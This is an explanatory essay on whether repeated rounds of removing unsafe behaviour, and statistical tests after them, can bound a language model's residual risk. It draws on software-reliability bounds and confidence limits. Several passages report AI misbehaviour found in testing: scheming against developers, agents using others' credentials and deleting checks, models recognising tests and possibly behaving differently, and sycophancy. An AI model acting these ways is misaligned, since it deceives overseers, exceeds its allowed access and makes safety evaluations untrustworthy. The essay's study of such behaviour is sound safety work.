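# Whether repeated removal of unsafe behaviours can bound the residual risk of a trained model

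## What does it mean to bound the risk that remains after removal?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Companies then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Developers therefore cannot read through a model and delete the parts that cause harm, as a programmer might with ordinary software. Instead, they test the model, look at what goes wrong, change the model and test again.

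A developer who repeats this loop may well see fewer failures each time, but it is less clear whether that decline can ever show that the remaining risk is below a stated number. Such a number is a bound, a ceiling on a quantity whose exact value is unknown. The question also matters to people outside AI companies. Twelve of these companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account.

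### One removal round

A removal round is one pass of finding unsafe behaviours in a model, changing the model to remove them, and testing the result. For example, a round might target a hypothetical chat model that sometimes gives dangerous advice when people ask it medical questions.

The testers start by collecting queries, say 10,000, partly from records of what patients ask and partly from their own attempts to make the model fail. The model answers each query, and a judge, which may be a doctor or a second model with written criteria, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Suppose the judge marks 40 answers as unsafe. Thirty of them give a parent the adult dose of a painkiller for a small child, and the other ten overlook a dangerous combination of medicines. The developers choose and apply a removal method for each type of failure, which changes the weights and so, strictly speaking,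 produces a new model. They then test the new model on two sets of queries. The 40 old queries show whether the known failures are gone. Fresh queries show whether the change extends to cases outside the training examples, such as the same dosing question about another drug, and whether the model has become worse at something else. If the model gives three more unsafe answers to the fresh queries, the next round begins with those.

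A round may end with no failures in the test. This result supports only an upper confidence bound on the failure rate (a number that lies above the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95%), and no finite test can bring that bound down to zero.

One of several ways to change the model is safety fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model on examples or rewards that favour safe answers. For example, doctors might write correct replies to a few thousand dosing questions, and training would then adjust the model's weights to make similar replies more likely. In a common variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer.

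Adversarial training uses much the same method but takes its examples from attackers. People or programs search for prompts that produce an unsafe answer, and the developers add each successful prompt, paired with a safe answer, to the training data.

Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups it with filtering training data as a way to prevent a model from having harmful knowledge in the first place. Unlearning suits the medical example poorly, because a model that no longer had information about a painkiller's toxic dose could not warn anyone about it.

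Editing and pruning change the model's internals directly. Researchers locate the weights or internal signals that contribute to the unsafe behaviour, then alter them (editing) or set them to zero (pruning). The outcome depends on whether they found the right parts and on what else those parts do.

With any of these methods, developers may delete a behaviour, which leaves the model as if it had never learned it, or only suppress it, which stops it from appearing on tested inputs while the model can still produce it. Filters and monitors differ from these methods because they work outside the model and leave its weights unchanged. Published results often combine the effects of changing the model with those of external safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, for instance, reports tests in which attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. The attack success rate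 fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the newer model also came with updated safeguards, so the improvement is that of the whole system, and how much retraining contributed is unknown.

### Query risk, residual risk and deployment risk

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely one time and dangerously the next. Query risk is the probability that the model answers one given query unsafely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five small open models that had been fine-tuned for safety. When the models always took the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random answers to each request, it had given at least one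 harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These requests were harmful by design, so the percentages do not carry over to ordinary use. But the results show that a model can answer a query safely once, or even a hundred times, when the query risk is still above zero.

Residual risk is the probability, or expected amount, of unsafe behaviour that remains in the model after the last removal round. In its simplest form it is an average of query risks, which weights each query by how often users send it:

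R = Σ p(c) · q(c)

Here q(c) is the query risk of query c, and p(c) is that query's share of all queries. Suppose that 99% of the medical model's queries carry a risk of one in ten million, and the remaining 1% carry a risk of one in 10,000. The average risk is about 1.1 in a million, and the 1% accounts for roughly nine tenths of it. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines residual risk the same way for robots and self-driving cars, with situations such as those in traffic in place of queries.

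Counting every failure equally ignores how severe each one is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the usual safety engineering definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A developer can do the same by replacing q(c) with the expected harm from an answer to c, but this requires putting a number on the harm.

Deployment risk is the probability of at least one unsafe output over all the queries a deployed model will receive. If n queries arrive independently and the average risk per query is r, then all the answers are safe with probability (1 − r)^n, and the deployment risk is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For a risk of one in a million per query, the formula gives the following:

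| Queries | Expected number of unsafe outputs | Deployment risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Angell and colleagues also use the example of a million queries a day, and round the probability of at least one unsafe output up to 1. The expected number of unsafe outputs, n · r, is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63% if failures are independent, because some days have none and others have two or three. If many users send the same bad query on the same day, failures cluster, and the chance of at least one falls while the expected number stays the same. In either case, n · r is an upper bound on deployment risk.

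The formula also gives the average risk per query that a developer needs to meet a target. For at most a 1% chance of any failure, the risk must be about one in 100 million over a million queries, and about one in 100 billion over a billion queries. As Angell and colleagues point out, people already send language models billions of queries a day. At that volume, almost any risk large enough for a test of realistic size to detect makes at least one failure close to certain. It therefore makes more sense to limit the rate of failures or the expected harm per year.

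The threshold is the level of residual risk that someone has set in advance as acceptable. He and colleagues give examples from other fields: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and for self-driving cars a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per population, which half of the respondents in one survey found acceptable. These numbers mean little without their units. For the medical model, one unsafe answer per million queries is a looser threshold than one per million patients, since a patient may ask fifty questions. The threshold must be set in advance because a developer who picks it after seeing the test results can always pick one that the model meets.

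### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that a model's risk is below one in a million can stand for at least three different claims.

The bound may refer to the average risk over a stated population of queries, such as the medical questions that users sent last month. It is written R < θ, where R is the average risk and θ is the threshold. He and colleagues call a proof of this kind "provable probabilistic safety" and argue that it is the realistic goal for complex systems. Such a bound allows for bad queries as long as users seldom send them. Suppose one wording always draws a lethal dose from the medical model and makes up one in ten million queries. It adds only one in ten million to the average, so the model may still meet a threshold of one in a million. But an attacker who discovers the wording will send nothing else, and the risk on the attacker's queries will be 100%. The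 bound does limit how common high-risk queries can be. If the average is below one in a million, at most one query in 10,000 can have a query risk above 1%, by Markov's inequality.

A much stronger claim is that q(c) < θ for every possible input c, however rare or strange. This implies the average bound for every population of queries, including the attacker's, so nobody needs to know in advance who will use the model or how. He and his colleagues discuss a strict version, which demands no failure in any scenario. They consider it impractical for systems that operate in complicated surroundings, because the computations grow too heavy and the proofs too conservative. To their knowledge, nobody has established it for a self-driving car on real roads. Language models also face a vast number of cases. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of just twenty pieces.

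Both claims concern one fixed set of weights. A bound that survives later changes must cover the tested model and every model that someone could make from it by a stated kind of change, such as fine-tuning on up to 1,000 new examples. The changes must be limited because enough retraining can bring back almost any behaviour. A developer needs this sort of bound if hospitals may fine-tune the medical model for their own use, or if anyone can download the weights. Even a proof for every input is not enough, because it may fail after a single update. Each round of removal also makes a new model, so a bound from round three does not automatically hold after round four. Successor models raise the same problem. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), relays the company's warning that the reasons to trust one generation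 of models may not be enough to trust a more capable one.

### Safety cases

A bound is useful mainly as part of a larger argument, such as a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the others, and document the risk that is left, called the residual risk. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Feakins and colleagues give an example from AI, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported that a form of training called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming (covertly working against the developers' intentions) from over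 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept what remains as residual risk. A bound would support that decision, though a rate measured in tests can serve as a bound only for situations that resemble the tests.

OpenAI has started to move towards this format. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. According to a Chinese report on it, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the safety-case process requires stronger evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend, throughout training, and this slows releases. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review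 before moving from research to staff use and from there to the public. During research, the company does not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, and also uses isolation and monitoring. The model's own residual risk is one component among several in such a safety case, so a fairly loose bound on it may be enough if the other safeguards catch most of the unsafe behaviour that remains.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that in much of the AI literature, a model counts as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at deployment, which they think would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. Engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development, and a test such as firing birds at the engine is only one step. By this standard, the case for a model's safety looks weak if it rests mainly on a clean test after ten removal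 rounds. The objection has less force against a numerical bound, which is a stronger claim than that nobody found a problem, but such a bound has to rest on conditions that somebody can check.

### What the loop needs

The five conditions are that testers can find the failures, each removal works, no removal adds new failures, removals do not affect each other, and the tests resemble actual use.

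A type of failure that no tester thinks of, and that random queries almost never trigger, survives every round of removal. Deliberate search helps find failures. For example, HeadTopics reports that OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and deleting checks that stood in the way. But this method alone cannot establish how often either happens in real use.

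Removal has to fix the failure itself, not just the case in the test report. If the medical model now gives the right child's dose for one painkiller but still gets the next one wrong, the developers have fixed only a test item. Removal can also make other behaviours worse. Feakins and colleagues mention that RLHF can increase sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would put a patient who insists on a double dose in more danger than before. One removal can also interfere with another. For example, training against dangerous combinations of medicines might bring back some of the dosing errors.

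A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by testing the final model afresh, since that test measures the combined result of all the rounds. But the bound then depends heavily on the test distribution, the population of queries from which the test queries come. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can shift the risk of a query by several orders of magnitude. Test questions worded like a medical textbook may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when a frightened parent asks. The model may also behave differently under test. According to HeadTopics' summary, OpenAI finds that more capable models more often recognise an artificial test. If they adjust their answers accordingly, even a very large test bounds the model's risk only while it is being tested.

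## Under what assumptions does each round provably lower the risk?

Since the early 1970s, engineers have used mathematical models to describe how programs improve under repeated testing and repair. In the simplest kind of model, the expected risk falls below any threshold if testing goes on long enough, and a short formula gives an upper bound on the remaining risk at each point. The assumptions of this simplest kind are reasonable for some ordinary programs but much harder to defend for a language model.

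### The N/(eT) bound

Suppose a system contains N separate faults, and fault i causes a failure on any given query with probability pᵢ, called its rate. Suppose also that developers notice each fault the first time it causes a failure and remove it permanently, without changing the rates of the other faults. In the medical model, for example, one fault might be overlooking kidney disease when recommending a painkiller. If this mistake occurs in one query out of 50,000, the fault's rate is 1/50,000. This rate depends on both how often patients with kidney disease ask about painkillers and how often the model then answers wrongly.

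A fault survives T test queries only if it appears in none of them, and the probability of that is (1 − pᵢ)^T. A surviving fault adds pᵢ to the failure rate, while a removed fault adds nothing. The expected failure rate after T queries is therefore

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^T

If one query can trigger two faults, the sum is slightly too high, which does no harm in an upper bound.

Developers do not know the individual rates, but they can do without them. Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), where e is about 2.718, each term is at most p · e^(−pT). This expression rises with p as long as p is below 1/T and falls after that. Its peak, at p = 1/T, is 1/(eT). No single fault can contribute more than this on average, so N faults together contribute at most

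N/(eT)

In *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) proved this bound for software in continuous use, with running time in place of the number of queries. Bishop (2002) derived the version for separate tests in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. The bound can be calculated from N and T alone, without failure data, which is unusual for a reliability forecast.

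With 1,000 faults and one million test queries, the expected failure rate is at most about 3.7 in 10,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developers need about 370 million queries. They can also apply the formula to the most serious failures alone. If only 20 of the 1,000 faults could kill a patient, about 7.4 million queries would lower the bound for those 20 to one in a million.

In practice developers repair faults in batches, at the end of each removal round. This does not affect the bound, because removing one fault does not change how often the others appear. But only new queries count towards T, because the old ones will all pass if removal is perfect. Bishop and Bloomfield left out repeated queries when they applied the bound to real test records.

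The bound limits the average failure rate over all possible test runs, so the rate after any one run can exceed it. A single fault with a rate of 1/T has a 37% chance of surviving, and if it does, the failure rate is e times the bound. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the true rate exceeds ten times the bound is at most 10%. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives sharper guarantees of this kind for the closely related unseen mass, which is the total probability of all failure types that testing has not yet shown.

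If the developers know only N and T, they cannot get a much tighter bound. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, studied the same sum and found cases that come close to the bound. When T is large, N faults that each have a rate of 1/(T + 1) almost reach it.

### Why returns diminish

The faults that matter most after T queries are those with a rate near 1/T. For one million queries, the formula gives the following:

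| Rate of the fault | Chance that it survives | Expected contribution to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically 0% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.00045 in a million |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.37 in a million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0.09 in a million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.01 in a million |

After ten million queries, testing has almost certainly caught the common faults, and the very rare ones seldom cause harm. The faults that add most to the remaining risk are therefore those that occur once in ten million queries. As testing continues, the developers are looking for rarer faults and gain less from each one they find.

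Suppose each round uses 10,000 fresh queries and the system again starts with 1,000 faults. The bound after the first round is 3.7%. The second round halves it, but the hundredth lowers it by only 1%. The expected gain from one further query shrinks even faster. Fault i appears with probability pᵢ, and removing it lowers the risk by pᵢ, so the expected gain after T queries is Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^T. This is at most 4N/(e²T²), so running ten times as many queries reduces the maximum expected gain from the next one to a hundredth of what it was.

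A round that finds no failures does not lower the risk, because the developers do not change the model. It still lowers the bound on the risk, because it is evidence that the remaining failures are rare.

### Growth curves and the 1/t law

With most reliability growth models, engineers record when failures occur during testing, fit a curve to the record and extend it into the future. The best-known curve comes from *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (Goel and Okumoto, 1979). It puts the expected number of failures up to time t at a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the number of faults that would eventually appear and b is the rate at which each one appears. The failure rate is ab · e^(−bt), which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than N/(eT).

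*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) explains that the curve is exact only if all faults have the same rate, though it is a fair first approximation in other cases. Over long periods, the curve's error can be large. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults with a rate of one in a million each. After ten million queries, the curve predicts a failure rate of 0.045 in a million. Now add ten faults with a rate of one in ten million each. They cause only 0.1% of the failures at the start, too few to notice in the early data. After ten million queries, they contribute 0.37 in a million, and the true failure rate is about nine times the predicted rate. The N/(eT) bound is 37 in a million, which is far too pessimistic here, but it holds with or without the ten extra faults. Lyu also reports Miller's result that a single failure history is not enough to distinguish between different patterns of fault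 rates.

Large programs improve more slowly than the exponential curve. Adams found in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems that the chance of test number t failing was roughly k/t, for some constant k. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball attribute this to large programs having faults with very different failure rates. Each fault's expected contribution falls exponentially, but as the common faults disappear, rarer ones come to cause most of the failures. If the faults' rates are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the exponentials add up to k/t. Every tenfold increase in testing then removes the same number of faults, about 2.3k, and these are typically ten times rarer than the faults removed by the previous tenfold increase.

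The k/t law describes what usually happens in large systems, while N/(eT) is an upper bound. The two can be fairly close. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if fault rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is too high by a factor of about 4.2. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the fault rates are normally distributed.

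Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the bound with records of real programs. In one experiment, engineers tested three versions of a program against each other and found 31 distinct faults. Most of the times between failures were at least as long as the bound predicts. The one clear exception came from a fault that a repair had introduced. Data from a telephone exchange also fitted reasonably well, apart from dips in reliability that probably came from new installations. For these comparisons, Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the number of faults already found, adding 50% for the exchange. The results are therefore encouraging about the shape of the bound, but are weaker evidence that anyone can state N in advance.

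### Removals that sometimes fail

Fine-tuning does not always remove the behaviour it targets. Suppose that each time a fault appears, the developers try to remove it and succeed with chance r, independently of all earlier attempts. On any one query, the fault appears and goes away with probability r · pᵢ, so it survives T queries with probability (1 − r · pᵢ)^T. Each fault now contributes at most pᵢ · e^(−r · pᵢ · T), which peaks at a rate of 1/(rT), and the bound becomes

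N/(erT)

If each repair attempt succeeds half the time, the developers need twice as many queries. With a success rate of one in ten, reaching the target of one in a million for 1,000 faults takes about 3.7 billion queries instead of 370 million. Bishop and Bloomfield get the same result for programmers who must see a fault cause d failures before they can identify and correct it. Their bound is Nd/(et), where d corresponds to 1/r, the average number of attempts needed when each succeeds with probability r. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, describes a similar allowance in a variant growth model by Goel and Okumoto, in which each repair lowers the expected number of faults by less than one.

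So unreliable removal slows the loop down without stopping it, but only if the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that a method removes 900 of the 1,000 faults at the first attempt and never removes the other 100. The success rate for first attempts is 90%, so the formula with r = 0.9 would give a failure rate of at most 4.1 in ten million after a billion queries. But if each resistant fault has a rate of one in 100,000, the failure rate can never drop below one in 1,000.

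For language models, the second case seems at least as likely as the first. If a few hundred corrected answers do not teach the medical model to ask about kidney disease, a few hundred more of the same kind may fail for the same reason. Developers can check for this by recording how often the same fault returns after a repair. If second and third attempts succeed much less often than first attempts, developers should not use the formula with the average value of r.

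### Faults that tests miss

The bound also assumes that a fault appears as often in testing as in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, treat these as separate rates. If a fault has rate u in use and rate d in testing, its expected contribution to the residual risk after T tests is u(1 − d)^T. When d is zero, this contribution remains u however large T is.

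For example, the developers of the medical model might test it only in English, while 2% of patients write in Portuguese. If the model gives one in 100 of those patients a dangerous answer because it misreads a Portuguese abbreviation, the fault has a rate of one in 5,000 in use and zero in testing. With 1,000 faults and a billion English test queries, the formula gives a bound of 0.37 in a million, but this fault alone causes failures at more than 500 times that rate. The bound also fails if the fault appears in the tests but the judge marks the answers as safe. More generally, Böhme (2018) notes in *Assurance in Software Testing* that statistical guarantees from testing cover only the kinds of failure that the checking method can recognise.

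The tests do not have to match use exactly. If every fault appears in testing at least 1/k times as often as in use, the same derivation gives a bound of kN/(eT). With k = 10, the developers need ten times as many queries for the same bound. Deliberate search can make k smaller than one, because testers who look for a fault may trigger it far more often than ordinary users do. Frankl and colleagues find that, in this case, targeted tests beat tests that imitate normal use. But the same k has to hold for every fault, including those that nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see how developers could establish that.

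Bishop shows how much a change of use can matter even when testing has reached every part of a program. In one example, a small program has two branches of equal length. Testing sends 99% of the runs down one branch and 1% down the other, but users then split evenly between the two. The bound rises about seventeenfold because half the runs now take the branch that was hardly tested. Brady and colleagues describe something similar from their own work in software development. After a team has tested a program until it finds few new bugs, another tester quickly finds several important ones.

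Developers of ordinary software often know little about how people use it. Shape of Code's *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (2026) calls reliable fault prediction almost impossible for this reason. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers is in a better position, because it can draw test queries from its own records. Those queries may still not represent what users will send next year, or what an attacker will send.

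### Counting faults in a neural network

To use the bound, developers need a value for N, which requires some idea of what a single fault is. Frankl and colleagues argue that the notion is unclear even for ordinary programs. Programmers change the code until a failure disappears and then call whatever they changed the fault, although a different change might have worked as well. They prefer to speak of a failure region, the set of inputs whose failures a particular change removes.

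That definition suits a neural network better than the idea of a faulty line of code. One could count all the unsafe answers that one removal eliminates as a single fault. In the example of the 30 wrong doses for children, there is one fault if a few corrected examples teach the model to adjust every dose to body weight. If training fixes only the drug in the example, there is one fault per drug. If it fixes only the exact question, there are at least 30 faults, and probably a vast number more among questions nobody has asked yet. N therefore depends on how far each correction generalises, which depends on the removal method as well as the model.

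Defining faults more broadly does not solve this problem. Suppose the developers treat 30 separate dosing errors as one fault, but each repair corrects only one of them. This divides N by 30, but it also lowers r, the chance that a repair removes the whole fault. If r falls to about one in 30, N/r and the bound stay about the same. A correction may also affect more than its own failure region, since training can create new faults or expose ones that other faults had hidden.

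Even with an agreed definition, nobody knows how to estimate N for a language model. Software engineers can make a rough estimate from the length of the code, because they have records of how many faults earlier programs of that size contained. The number of weights in a neural network can't be used in a comparable way. Estimating N from the failures themselves is unreliable even for ordinary software. The paper *Software models* reports that the standard method for the Jelinski-Moranda model, an early relative of the Goel-Okumoto model, sometimes gives an infinite number of faults.

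After a million queries, the bound is above 100%, and so uninformative, once N exceeds about 2.7 million. If each possible wording counts as its own fault, N is far larger than that. With no limit on N, no general bound of this type exists. Berend and Kontorovich prove that with infinitely many types, the expected unseen mass can fall arbitrarily slowly. More testing would still help, but nobody could say in advance how much was enough.

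The argument that Brady and colleagues use for the 1/t law also gives a weaker bound that does not require knowing N. If removals never raise the failure rate, the expected rate after T queries is no higher than the average rate over those queries. When developers remove each fault at its first failure, that average is the expected number of faults removed, divided by T. A developer who has removed 400 faults in a million queries can therefore put the expected failure rate at no more than about 4 in 10,000, subject to chance variation in the count. If each removal fixes only the exact query that failed, the bound shows only that the final model is no worse than the average version tested, and this still assumes that no removal makes the model worse elsewhere.

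## How can testing bound what remains after the last round?

A developer who cannot count a model's faults or be sure that every repair worked can still run a black-box test after the last round, measuring how often the model fails without considering how it was made. This test doesn't need the fault count or the assumptions about each removal that the N/(eT) bound requires. It needs only random queries from the right population and a judge that recognises unsafe answers, but the number of queries must be very large.

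### The rule of three

Suppose the testers draw n queries independently from the test distribution, and the medical model answers all of them safely. If its average risk is R, the probability of such a clean test is (1 − R)^n. The testers can rule out every value of R that makes this probability smaller than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out is the 95% upper confidence bound U, which solves

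(1 − U)^n = 0.05

The solution is U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is very close to

U ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test of n queries with no failures supports a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. A clean test of 3,000 queries therefore supports a bound of one in 1,000, and three million clean queries support one in a million. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the exact formula to limit false alarms in a detector of AI-written text, gives 2,995 as the minimum sample size for a bound below one in 1,000.

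Raising the confidence level increases the bound only modestly, to 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Lowering the threshold takes proportionally more queries, so halving it doubles the number needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies such bounds to control systems trained by trial and error, keeps the confidence level separate from the threshold because the confidence level covers only the uncertainty of a finite test. A 95% confidence level means that if testers repeated the whole procedure many times, at most 5% of their bounds would lie below the true rate, not that this particular model has a 95% probability of being safe.

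The bound already allows for the randomness of the model's answers, as long as each test query is a new draw. Ten answers to each of 300 queries are not a substitute for 3,000 queries. If one query in 500 always leads the model to give a lethal dose, a sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no such query, however often the model answers each one. Many questions from the same patient, or many variants of one template, cause a milder form of the same problem. The testers must also fix n in advance or use a sequential method that allows for early stopping, because watching the results and stopping when they look favourable gives several chances to pass by luck.

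### When some answers fail

Clopper and Pearson published the general form of this bound in 1934. For k failures in n queries, U is the failure rate at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with a probability of only 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i queries out of n. Statistical software can compute U directly because it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the rule of three.

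| Unsafe answers in 10,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Queries for a bound of one in a million with the same number of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.078% | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 17 million |
| 40 | 0.40% | 0.52% | 52 million |

The upper bound is only 30% above the observed rate with 40 failures, but about 2.6 times the observed rate with three, so most of it then reflects uncertainty. The method also gives a lower bound, but this is often uninformative for rare failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the lower bound was zero because a language model produced no harmful output in the sample. The model could have been harmless, or its failures could have been too rare to appear in the sample.

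A model can therefore meet a threshold of one in a million with three known failures, if the test is large enough. But the bound applies only to the model as tested, with those failures still in it. Most developers would want to repair them, and the bound does not cover the repaired model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. As far as they can see, the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without any failure caused by the repair. Unless developers make further assumptions about their repairs, the count of clean queries restarts at zero after each one.

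### Why testing alone cannot support very low rates

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software for aircraft, railways and industrial plants. They ask what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their model, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is therefore 50%, and the chance of another ten thousand is only 9%. The aircraft threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour requires roughly a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours. To reach that, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

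An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that prior trust. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the target is a 50% chance that the program runs for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. The observer must almost believe the target is met before the test begins. A good track record doesn't justify such a belief. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, a similar calculation gives the eleventh a 92% chance of doing so. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the orders of magnitude required.

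According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because many copies can answer queries at the same time. If generating and judging an answer costs one cent, a bound of one in a million costs $30,000, which is affordable, but a bound of one in a billion costs $30 million. To show that the risk of any failure during a deployment is at most 1%, testers need, by the rule of three, 300 times as many test queries without a failure as the model will ever answer for users. For a billion user queries, the average risk per query must be about one in 100 billion, which requires 300 billion test queries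 at a cost of $3 billion. Actual use produces large numbers of queries for free, but users are then the ones who discover the failures.

### Estimating the unseen mass

A sealed test can begin only after the last repair. Before that, developers may want to know how much risk would remain if they repaired every type of failure found so far. This is the unseen mass. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it, which he credited to Alan Turing:

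s/n

Here s is the number of failure types that appeared exactly once in n queries.

In the first test of the medical model, 10,000 queries produced 40 unsafe answers: 30 wrong doses for children and ten dangerous combinations of medicines. Suppose 18 of the wrong doses concern paracetamol, seven ibuprofen and two naproxen, while the other three each concern a different drug. Six of the dangerous combinations involve the same pair of medicines, and the other four each involve a different pair. If each drug or pair counts as one type, seven types appeared exactly once. The estimated unseen mass is 7/10,000, or 0.07%. Perfectly repairing every known type would therefore cut the failure rate from about 0.4% to about 0.07%.

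This works because a query's failure would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 queries only if its type appears exactly once in the sample. So s/n is the share of queries that would each have revealed a new type if it had come after all the others, and on average it equals the unseen mass after n − 1 queries. The unseen mass after n queries is slightly smaller. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, show that the average difference is at most 1/n.

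The estimate depends on what counts as one type, though it does not require the total number of faults N. If the developers recognise only two types, wrong doses and dangerous combinations, the estimate is zero because neither appeared exactly once. If they count every unsafe answer as its own type, the estimate is 0.4%, the same as the original failure rate. A type should again be the set of failures that one repair eliminates, but the developers may not know that set until they have tried the repair.

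In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to automated software testing by treating testing as a problem in ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rain forest uses the number of species caught only once to estimate how many remain undiscovered, and a tester can do the same with program behaviours. Böhme ran a widely used testing tool on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as testing continued, even though the tool chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which violates the assumption of random sampling.

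When a test finds no failures, s is zero and so is the estimate, which makes it useless as a bound. Böhme avoids this by counting every kind of behaviour, including harmless ones. The first failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so the probability of seeing something new is at least as high as the probability of a failure. This limit is usually loose for a language model, because harmless answers vary widely. If 120 kinds of answer each appeared exactly once in 10,000 queries without a failure, the estimate would be 1.2%, forty times the bound from the rule of three.

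Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use s/n to help decide whether to release a program. They treat each trial user's report as if it came from a randomly chosen future user, so that s/n estimates the probability that the next user meets an undiscovered defect. This requires a record of every encounter with a defect, such as automatic crash reports. Public bug lists are unsuitable because users usually report a defect only once, however many people it affects. The estimate also applies only to the version that users tried, because repairing one defect can expose others that it had hidden.

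The estimate s/n, which they call a conservative upper bound, is one only on average. In their own simulation, a program has 20 defects that each affect 5% of users. After 25 encounters, the estimate averages 29.3% and the unseen mass 27.7%, but the estimate is at least as high as the unseen mass in only 53% of samples. That share rises to 57% after 50 encounters and 89% after 100. By then, users have found all 20 defects in about 89% of samples, so the estimate cannot be too low in those. It is too low in nearly all the others, where at least one defect with a rate of 5% is still undiscovered. To reach 5%, the estimate would need at least five defects that appeared exactly once, which almost never happens.

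Bubeck and colleagues, who wanted to find dangerous faults in power grids, give a version that holds with high confidence for any distribution of types. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the unseen mass is no larger than

s/n + (1 + √2) · √(ln(4/δ)/n)

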